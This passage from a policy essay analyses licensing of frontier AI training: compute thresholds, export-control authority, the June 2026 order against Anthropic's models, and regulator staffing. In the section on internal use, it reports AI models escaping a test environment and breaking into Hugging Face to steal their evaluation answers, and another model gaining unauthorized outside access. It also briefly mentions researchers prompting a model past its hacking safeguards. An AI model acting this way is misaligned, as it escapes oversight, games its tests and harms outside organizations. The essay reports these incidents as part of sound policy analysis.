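Lower precision would shorten these times further, because chips work roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones and the Commission counts an operation the same at any precision.

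Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^27 operations on the largest of these clusters, and finishes its compute estimate the day before the run starts. If it took the full two weeks the AI Act allows for notification, its notice would arrive 13 days into the run. By then the cluster would have performed about 4 × 10^26 operations, 40 times the European threshold, and 19 days would remain. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission must give a company at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. Even if officials issued findings on the day the notice arrived, the run would end before the company's response was due.

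The FRONTIER Act would give the government even less warning, because it would not require developers to give notice of individual runs. Large developers would send the under secretary a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, so this 32-day run could begin and end between two summaries.

If a developer can't begin a training run without a licence, a slow review delays the developer rather than reducing the regulator's chance to intervene. Requiring notice some months before the start would give the regulator much of the same time, but not the power to refuse.

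### Where the threshold fails

If better training methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, in two years a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with only 2.5 × 10^25 operations and would not need a licence. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary only raise the threshold, which seems inconsistent with its instruction to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to take account of advances in algorithms. The under secretary would review the threshold at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

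*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* is right to point out that the 10^26 threshold can be raised but not lowered. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction, and can also designate a particular model below it for the stricter duties. There is still a case for the one-way rule, because cheaper hardware will bring more ordinary companies above 10^26 and Congress may not want an agency to extend its own reach.

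Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. After the main run, developers have the model attempt tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how OpenAI used this method in September 2024 to build o1, which works through a question at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers once spent about 1 percent of their training compute after the main run, but by mid-2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected it to grow.

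The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this by counting the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would cross 10^26 two-thirds of the way through the second stage. A licensing regulator would therefore need a forecast of the whole program, because otherwise the application would arrive when most of the work was over. A count of training operations does not cover the other half of o1's method, which is that the same model often does better when its user pays for more computing time per question.

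Adding up the stages also makes it harder to split a run. A cloud provider may be unable to tell that two jobs in different months belong to the same model, so the regulator depends on the developer's records, which need accounting rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training data produced by other models, and the compute used in runs that fail and restart. Eleven days after they published, the Commission settled some of these questions for Europe. Its total includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even discarded samples, and to train any models merged into the new one. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments that only teach the researchers something, and the training of a parent model in distillation, where a small model is trained on a larger one's outputs.

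The distillation rule looks like the weakest of these, because a small model can gain much of a large model's ability while its own compute total stays low. The Commission also accepts any good-faith estimate accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that had used slightly more than 10^25.

The threshold at least applies before release, which matters because a model can do harm while it is still inside the company. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered two recent incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web, they did it to steal the answers to their own evaluation. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized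 access to three outside organizations during testing.

The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, and an emergency order could suspend that use. It also requires developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, whether or not anyone is harmed. The government's power to act is much narrower. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticises it for letting the government see a lot but "still only act on large events". A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably trigger a report, but a halt would require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

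### The AI Office at work

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations presents systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most advanced models. The developer can contest this by showing that its model is not among the most capable, but not by pointing to its safeguards. Its duties, which include testing the model, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure, continue while the Commission considers the argument. In the Commission's view, these duties apply from the start of the main training run.

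Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require changes, recall the model from the market, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. A lawyer told The Next Web that refusing information or blocking an evaluation is grounds for a fine "on its own". Before August the Commission had to rely on persuasion, and it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

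The office used its new powers quickly. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported the first formal requests for information in early September. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the office documents after the summer's break-ins, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On October 9 the European Commission convened its panel of independent scientists to discuss models that escape control and AI systems that improve themselves.

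Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the office can demand answers from labs but has not yet shown that it can change what they do.

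The main legal dispute is whether the act applies during research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Both break-ins happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that the act doesn't cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

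The Commission's guidelines partly support that view. They require developers to assess risks continuously from the start of the main training run and to report serious cyberattacks related to a model. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. The answer may depend largely on whether the models were already on sale, since the exclusion ends once a model reaches the market. A model that a company never releases in Europe would be the hardest case. An American licensing law could avoid the problem by applying its duties directly to training and internal use.

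### Objections to licensing

The most obvious objection to licensing is cost. Belfield replies that compliance would cost a small fraction of what development does, and that only a few companies carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year each. This is convincing about paperwork, but less so about the cost of waiting for a decision. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle H100s cost $4.8 million a day. A month's delay could then cost about $140 million, as much as the 29-day run itself. That is close to a worst case, because the developer could use the chips for other work or apply while it was still building the cluster. Licensing would still be expensive if the regulator couldn't tell developers when it would decide.

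Licensing might also entrench the largest firms, which can afford compliance staff that newcomers can't. Belfield replies that the price of chips already keeps newcomers out. He expects that by 2030 the largest runs could need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and data centers drawing five gigawatts. His argument holds for the very largest runs, but a well-funded start-up could raise $140 million, so a threshold fixed at 10^26 would also cover smaller companies. The European Commission has promised to give particular consideration to companies bringing their first model of this class to market. A licensing agency could similarly offer them help and faster decisions, though it could hardly accept weaker security from a small company whose model was just as dangerous.

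The objection about false precision is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law often uses proxies, but they know of no research finding that models become especially dangerous at 10^26. A sharp line also gives companies a reason to stay just under it, and regulators then have to spend their time checking compute calculations. Belfield concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but he still prefers compute because a model may already have caused harm or been stolen by the time anyone can test it.

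Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead, using a trigger such as annual spending on AI research or on compute. OpenAI would then be covered however small o1-mini was. This would also remove most of the reward for gaming the compute count. But a training licence has to attach to a particular event, and a spending test only identifies companies. A regulator could use spending to decide which companies it supervises, and a compute threshold, set well below the frontier, to decide which of their runs need approval. A mistake in the threshold would then matter less, because the regulator would already have the right to ask those companies about everything else they were training.

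## How far export-control law reaches inside the country

The government can require a licence for AI training only if a law authorises it, and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) is the only federal licensing law regularly applied to AI hardware. ECRA governs dealings with foreigners, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used it in a way that also cut off Americans' access to two AI models. How far the law reaches inside the country is therefore now a practical question.

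### What counts as an export

BIS administers ECRA through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whose coverage is very broad. According to *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, an item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States or originated there. Some foreign-made items also qualify because they contain American parts or depend on American technology. Every AI chip in Texas is therefore subject to the EAR, but owning one does not require a licence. The duty to get a licence comes from a transaction: an export, a reexport between foreign countries, or a transfer within a foreign country.

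When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the EAR treat this as an export (a "deemed export") to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. So if a chip designer would need a licence to email a blueprint to China, it also needs one to show the blueprint to a Chinese engineer on a work visa in California.

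If an American developer trains a model with 10^27 operations in its own Texas data center, with American staff and chips it bought in the United States, it has exported nothing, because nothing crosses a border and no foreign person receives anything. It therefore needs no export licence, however dangerous the model might be.

Employing foreign engineers would only slightly extend BIS's authority over a domestic training run. The deemed-export rule could cover the model's weights if they were on the control list. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule added some weights to that list in January 2025, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Even with the AI Diffusion Rule in force, BIS could have controlled which employees handled the weights, but not whether the run went ahead.

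### Renting American chips from abroad

Foreign companies can also rent American chips through the cloud. BIS addressed cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins summarizes. In 2009 it said that a company supplying computing power is not the exporter when its customer sends the results abroad. In 2011 it concluded that such a company needs no deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it said that using cloud software without downloading it involves no export of the software. The opinions cover particular questions about cloud providers and are not a complete set of rules, but the industry has relied on them since.

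The remote-access rule of November 2026 works around these opinions by licensing the supply of chips rather than the customer's use of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule targets data centers in third countries. When a data center in Virginia buys chips from an American seller, nothing is exported, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent access to chips there, though it can no longer easily do so in Malaysia.

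The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the transactions that BIS can license. *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Rep. Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. But the definition lists no countries, so a future secretary could apply it to a customer in France.

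The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. A Senate version has been with the Banking Committee since December 2025. Supporters were still pressing for the bill in late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Sen. Dave McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors, has said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model by remote access to American chips. A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Neither bill would affect an American company renting American chips.

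### The June 2026 order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one, and their report reached the government.

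The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described the flaw as narrow and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models, including much weaker ones, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Commerce has not published an evaluation that would settle the matter.

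At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The letter also contained a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not cover.

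Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person regardless of country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that BIS had mostly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

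The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. His letter did not mention Fable. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that in the letter he also reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable was back on sale the next day.

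By then Anthropic had made several concessions. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government expanded early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. No statute plainly lets the Commerce Department demand these things from an American developer, but it got them by negotiating while the company's best products were switched off.

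### Is access a release?

The legal case against the order begins with the deemed-export rule, which Commerce had to rely on to cover foreign nationals inside the United States. The rule requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chat with a model is not a release, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS itself said in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. For users abroad, Commerce's own 2014 opinion on cloud software is an obstacle.

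Commerce would probably point to distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Access might therefore amount to a slow transfer of what the model can do. The essay's reply is an analogy with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. If that laborious extraction doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should. This is a good reply to the June letter, but it is less secure for the future because BIS could rewrite the regulation that contains the exclusion.

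Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that if Fable wrote instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might be "technology", which the user would plainly have received. But Lutnick's letter imposed the licence on the models and identified no controlled items that their answers would help someone build. To justify cutting off all foreign access on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which is the factual point in dispute.

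Rozenshtein thinks a control on the weights would fit the law best but achieve the least. Weights stay on the company's servers, so ordinary users never receive them. The control would restrict foreign employees, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the problem.

On the text of the rules, and on BIS's past reading of them, the order's challengers seem to have the better argument. Some export lawyers defend the order. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive because export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a cautious official stops the transfer first and argues about the technical merits later. That is a fair account of what export controls are for, but it assumes that a transfer was taking place.

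No court appears to have decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada that had built its platform on Fable, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to vacate the order, arguing that it exceeded both ECRA and the president's emergency economic powers. A week later the government lifted the controls, which left little for the judge to order, though Legion could point to Lutnick's reservation on June 26 as a sign that they might return. Anthropic, the company with the most at stake, negotiated instead of suing, so the government gave up the order without having to defend it.

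ECRA also makes such suits harder to win by exempting BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge an agency for skipping required steps or reasoning badly. A challenger generally has to show that BIS acted entirely outside its statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

### Who had to agree

Three other departments review applications for export licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the June letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He said that is-informed letters don't necessarily follow the process for licences, and he attributed the assessment of the models to CAISI. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that developers are now aware of the "tools at our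 disposal" for restricting a model's spread.

His explanation fits the military-intelligence provision better than the emerging-technology one. In a June 18 letter, two Democrats and two Republicans had asked Lutnick about the emerging-technology provision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They understood ECRA to require an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and they asked what allowed the department to skip those steps. A general statement that letters need no review doesn't answer that question.

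Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and wants a statute to set out a procedure that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the June order did not meet that standard. As the order's target, the company would naturally prefer a procedure that gave it more time and a right to see the evidence. But Rep. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, made much the same complaint about private letters replacing rules that apply equally to everyone.

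### Other statutes the government might try

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) goes further than ECRA in one respect. It lets the president control dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. A president might use it to cut off a foreign company that rents American chips. It does not reach the Texas developer, which has no foreign owner, supplier or customer.

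The Defense Production Act applies directly to American industry. President Biden used its information-gathering powers for the reporting duty that ended in January 2025. The act also lets a president require companies to put defense orders ahead of other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Those powers might let a president claim some of a developer's computing time. It would be much harder to use them to ban training large models without permission, since Congress wrote the act to get things made. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it.

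Courts have become less willing to let agencies read statutes this broadly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, even though the act lets the president regulate imports. A licensing system for domestic training that relied on the word "export" in ECRA would be an obvious target for a legal challenge.

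Judges still give the executive more room on national security, but how much is hard to predict. Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a supply-chain risk in early 2026, has produced opposite results under two laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found unconstitutional retaliation and wrote of the government's evidence, "The record is slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). An agency might therefore win a case about a foreign threat on thin evidence, but it would be unwise to base a permanent domestic licensing system on that possibility.

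### What a domestic licensing law would have to contain

ECRA regulates exports, so Congress would first have to pass a law that regulates training runs themselves, specifies which runs it covers, and bars companies from starting one of those runs without a licence. The law would also have to let officials demand records, enter data centers and halt a run. Its inspection terms would need particular care because the Fourth Amendment limits warrantless searches of businesses.

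Congress would also need to set a standard for refusing a licence. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two that the government could have applied in June. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do more than existing models already allow. Under a capability standard, a dangerous ability is enough to refuse a licence, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defense that other models could find the same flaws is strong under the first standard but irrelevant under the second.

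The capability standard looks more workable for training licences. Nobody can compare a model with its rivals before it exists, and an official who waits for proof that it is uniquely dangerous may act too late. But almost every frontier model has some ability that an official could call dangerous. Congress would have to name the abilities and say how severe they must be, or the agency could refuse nearly any licence.

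The procedure matters as much as the standard. The four House members gave a serviceable checklist when they asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether the department had judged other models in the same way, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restriction and who would decide. A statute could require written reasons, a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal, with a classified hearing where necessary. Two of the members, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, proposed the FRONTIER Act five weeks later, and its provisions for emergency orders address some of these points for models that threaten imminent catastrophe.

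### Widening the bureau's mandate

Congress could grant the same powers without creating a new agency by writing them into ECRA and giving them to BIS. This might take little drafting, as the Remote Access Security Act shows. The House text inserts "remote access" alongside exports in ten sections of the statute, changes "export controls" to "controls" in several places, and leaves nearly everything else alone. BIS's licensing procedure and its civil and criminal penalties would then apply to remote access. A further amendment could add training runs above a threshold, and BIS could take applications through a system that companies already know.

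The amendment's main legal drawback is that it would apply rules and purposes designed for export controls to domestic activity. Congress exempted export controls from ordinary administrative procedure because they concern foreign policy and defense. If that exemption carried over unchanged, BIS could license a purely domestic business with fewer checks than most regulators face, perhaps by private letter. ECRA's purposes also fit poorly because they concern foreign powers and national security, while a model that escapes its developer's control might endanger the public without any foreigner being involved. Congress could fix both problems by adding a separate chapter for domestic training with its own purpose, standard and right of appeal, but that would mean writing most of the statute a new regulator would need.

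Enacting any such amendment may be the harder part. The House first passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. That bill would restrict only foreigners, and few House members have voted against it. A licence requirement for American companies training models at home would have many more opponents.

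## Staff, budget and technical expertise

If Congress added domestic AI training to BIS's mandate, the bureau would have to find people who could judge a training plan, and it is already struggling to handle export licences.

### What Congress has paid for

Congress funded 403 positions at BIS in fiscal year 2013 and 585 in 2024, according to GAO. These counts include vacant positions. Of the 182 added positions, 104 went to a new office that screens foreign technology in American supply chains, and most of the others went to enforcement. The unit that decides on licences had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the number of applications it processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, or from about 114 per position to 174.

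In its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for $303 million and 830 positions, up from $191 million and 585 positions in 2024. Congress enacted $235 million, an increase of $44 million according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which is lobbying for more. For fiscal year 2027, the administration wants $450 million and 1,077 positions.

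Sources disagree about whether the 1,077 positions in the 2027 request are the total or the increase. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* treats them all as new posts. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm, reports the figure as part of the overall request and lists the new posts separately. The figure is probably the total. In Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*, the under secretary told Congress that enforcement would grow from 299 positions to 669 and licensing would gain 38 technical experts. With the 40 posts for tariff investigations that the law firm lists, the increase comes to 448. A total of 1,077 would therefore mean a current base of 629, a plausible rise from 585. An increase of 1,077 would include more than 600 posts that nobody has described.

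The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8845* (2026), which the Appropriations Committee approved in May, would provide the full $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the bill it released in November, lists $414.2 million. Neither bill is law. Congress has instead passed a stopgap that runs until December 11, 2026 (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). Such measures generally hold agencies near the previous year's level, so BIS has probably begun the new fiscal year on about $235 million.

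Even the full amount would mostly pay for investigators, with 370 of the 448 new posts going to enforcement and 38 to specialized engineers. The engineers would work out which exports need a licence and testify in criminal cases. The published breakdown includes no posts for evaluating AI models or the plans for training them.

### Departures and delays

By April 2026, BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a fall of 19 percent, according to personnel figures in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in the trade paper Transport Topics. The fall is a net figure, so more than 101 people may have left. The figures imply a staff of about 430, not far above the number of posts the bureau had in 2013.

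The licensing unit at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lost nearly a fifth of its 218 people, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licences. Ten of its twelve most senior jobs have changed hands since the start of 2025. BIS hoped to add 100 staff by July 2026, but Congress had set aside most of the new money for enforcement.

In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked BIS to explain why its licensing had slowed. She cited Politico's figure of 62 days for the average processing time in 2025, compared with 38 days in 2023. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, which she put at 20 percent below the average for 2019 to 2023. Multiplying the daily rate of decisions by the average wait gives a rough estimate of pending applications, which on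 these figures rose from about 4,000 to about 5,200.

A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that the lower output was due to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. The shutdown began on October 1, 2025, just after the end of the fiscal year covered by the bureau's latest annual report, so it can't explain the count of 30,500. The fall in applications probably explains a good part of the lower output. But a fully staffed office should have become faster with fewer applications to process.

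Chip companies report much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, 56 percent of respondents said their reviews took more than 180 days on average. The regulations give BIS 90 days, not counting certain pauses, to resolve an application or refer it to the president. The survey had only 31 substantive responses, and firms with complaints were more likely to answer, so it is a poor guide to the average exporter. It may still be the more relevant evidence here, because about two-thirds of the firms were in the semiconductor industry. Some firms also said BIS lacked staff who understood semiconductors.

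Enforcement is short of staff too. BIS's 2026 budget request puts the average agent's load at 26 cases and 19 leads, "far above comparable agencies." The bureau was asking for money when it wrote that, but Congress seems to have accepted that the load was too heavy.

Nobody can say exactly how many people BIS needs. GAO found that the bureau has no long-term workforce plan and makes its staffing requests one year at a time. Its last bureau-wide plan, a 2016 assessment, was meant to guide five years of budgets, but GAO found no mention of it in the bureau's requests after fiscal year 2017. A 2024 assessment called for more staff, but BIS did not give the auditors the model behind the assessment's numbers. BIS counts licences and inspections but does not measure how long each takes. That would be a bad starting point for a new program, because BIS could not use its records to estimate how many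 engineers a training licence would require, or for how long.

### Shortage or management

More money would help only if a staff shortage is causing the delays. In CSIS's *Management Matters*, William Reinsch, who once ran BIS, blames the bureau's current leadership instead. He writes that every application now has to go to Kessler, and that the only reliable way to get a decision is for a senior executive to meet Kessler in person. He also says the leadership forced out experienced officials and told the remaining staff not to stay in touch with industry.

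Bloomberg's sources similarly say Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and has a computer system for doing so. At 30,500 applications a year, he would have about 120 to review each working day, which would take ten hours at five minutes each. He presumably looks closely at some and lets most pass, but an application can still be delayed when he is busy.

The person familiar with BIS's operations acknowledged that the administration exercises more control but denied that this had caused a backlog. A White House spokesman said the government had stopped "lackadaisically rubberstamping" sensitive decisions. Kessler points to enforcement, where penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Closer review of sensitive exports is reasonable, and some applications ought to take longer, but closer review is harder to defend for the many routine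 ones.

The CSIS survey helps somewhat to separate the two causes. Several firms said applications for China were waiting at the final approval stage for policy guidance from BIS's leaders. More licensing officers would not speed up an application that the officers have already finished with. Firms that counted China as a main market reported a median wait of 210 days. The others reported 135, which is also well over the limit, so a hold on Chinese business can't be the whole explanation. With only 20 firms in the first group and seven in the second, the difference is suggestive at best.

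Management and staffing problems are probably both causes, and each makes the other worse. If experienced officers leave because their superiors don't trust them, and their replacements are inexperienced, the superiors have a better reason to check everything.

A new agency with its own budget would address the shortage, but it could easily repeat the management problem. Its head might hold applications while the White House negotiated with a foreign government, or deal privately with chief executives. The second risk could be worse with only a handful of frontier developers to regulate. A deadline in the rules would not be enough, given that only 22 percent of the surveyed firms reported an average review within BIS's 90 days. Personal review would be less of an obstacle in itself, since an agency that decided 30 training licences a year could reasonably expect its head to read every one.

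### What a dedicated regulator would need

The table gives a rough estimate of the staff needed by a regulator with all the powers except export licensing, which nearly every proposal leaves with BIS. It assumes 30 training runs above the threshold each year and 100 large data centers. Both numbers are illustrative, and the staff required would rise or fall with them.

| Power | Skills | Assumed work | Staff |
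|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Engineers who can check a compute estimate; accountants for chip records | Filings on 30 runs and 100 data centers | 20 |
| Training licences | Machine-learning researchers; specialists in security, biology and hacking | 30 applications, each taking six people two months | 35 |
| Export controls | Chip engineers who can work with BIS | Liaison only | 5 |
| Inspection | Data-center and network engineers; investigators | Two visits a year to each site, each taking four people two weeks with the write-up | 35 |
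| Halting a run | Duty officers; trial lawyers | Two desks staffed day and night, plus lawyers | 15 |

That makes 110 people. Adding 50% for management, rule-writing, legal work and computer systems brings the total to 165. BIS's staffing requests give some idea of the cost. The 38 technical experts it has requested would cost $11.7 million, or about $308,000 each. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that 290 agents and 23 support specialists would cost nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 each. At $400,000 to $500,000 per post, the regulator would cost roughly $65 million to $85 million a year. It would also have to pay to rent chips for large-scale testing of models.

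This is modest compared with the $215 million increase the president wants for BIS. If ten developers shared it through fees, each would pay at most $8.5 million, far less than the $140 million that a month's delay to a large run might cost them under the assumptions used earlier. Lutnick has argued that fines would cover the cost of new BIS agents. A safety regulator should not rely on fines, because its income would fall whenever companies complied.

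Hiring technical staff would be harder than securing a budget. The standard federal pay scale stops just under $200,000 a year, while frontier labs advertise research jobs at $300,000 to $500,000 or more before equity. Congress could let a safety regulator set its own pay scale, as it has done for the Securities and Exchange Commission and the bank regulators, but even those agencies could not match a lab's full offer. The regulator would have to recruit people who care about the work or who want a few years in government before returning to industry, and the second group would bring conflicts of interest that the agency would have to police.

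### Two start-ups

Britain's AI Security Institute is the most encouraging example. The government announced it in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. The responsible department had one full-time frontier AI researcher when the taskforce's first chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived that June. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff and had published tests of five models. Later that year it and its American counterpart, now CAISI, tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, in the same range as the estimate above.

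The institute had the unusual advantages of the prime minister's backing and salaries of up to about £145,000 for technical staff, far more than most civil servants earn. It also relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily, so it didn't have to write binding rules, decide licence applications or defend its decisions in court. Its record shows that a government can recruit capable model testers within a year or so, but is less useful for predicting when a regulator could exercise legal powers.

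OICTS, the supply-chain office inside the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives some indication of how long a new regulatory office takes to issue rules. President Trump signed the order behind it in May 2019. BIS added the office in fiscal year 2022 and gave it 104 posts the next year, after a contractor had estimated its workload. In January 2025 the office issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars, with software restrictions that begin with model year 2027. The rule came more than five years after the order, but only about three years after the office was created.

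About half of OICTS's roughly 85 staff, including its two top officials, left or were pushed out after Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg. Kessler told Congress that the office is concentrating on carrying out the car rule and that he expects its workload to remain steady, so he requested no additional money for it. The office still functions, but a new regulator inside a department could lose its staff, and much of their expertise, just as quickly.

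Judging from these cases, a dedicated regulator might start checking reports within a year of receiving its funding. It might need two or three years before it could make competent decisions on training licences. Starting regular inspections backed by enforceable rules could take three to five years, especially if companies sued. BIS could save time on inspection because it already has trained investigators, field offices and the authority to bring cases. It would save much less time on judging training plans, because it would have to hire nearly all the staff for that work or borrow them from CAISI.

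### One pool of experts

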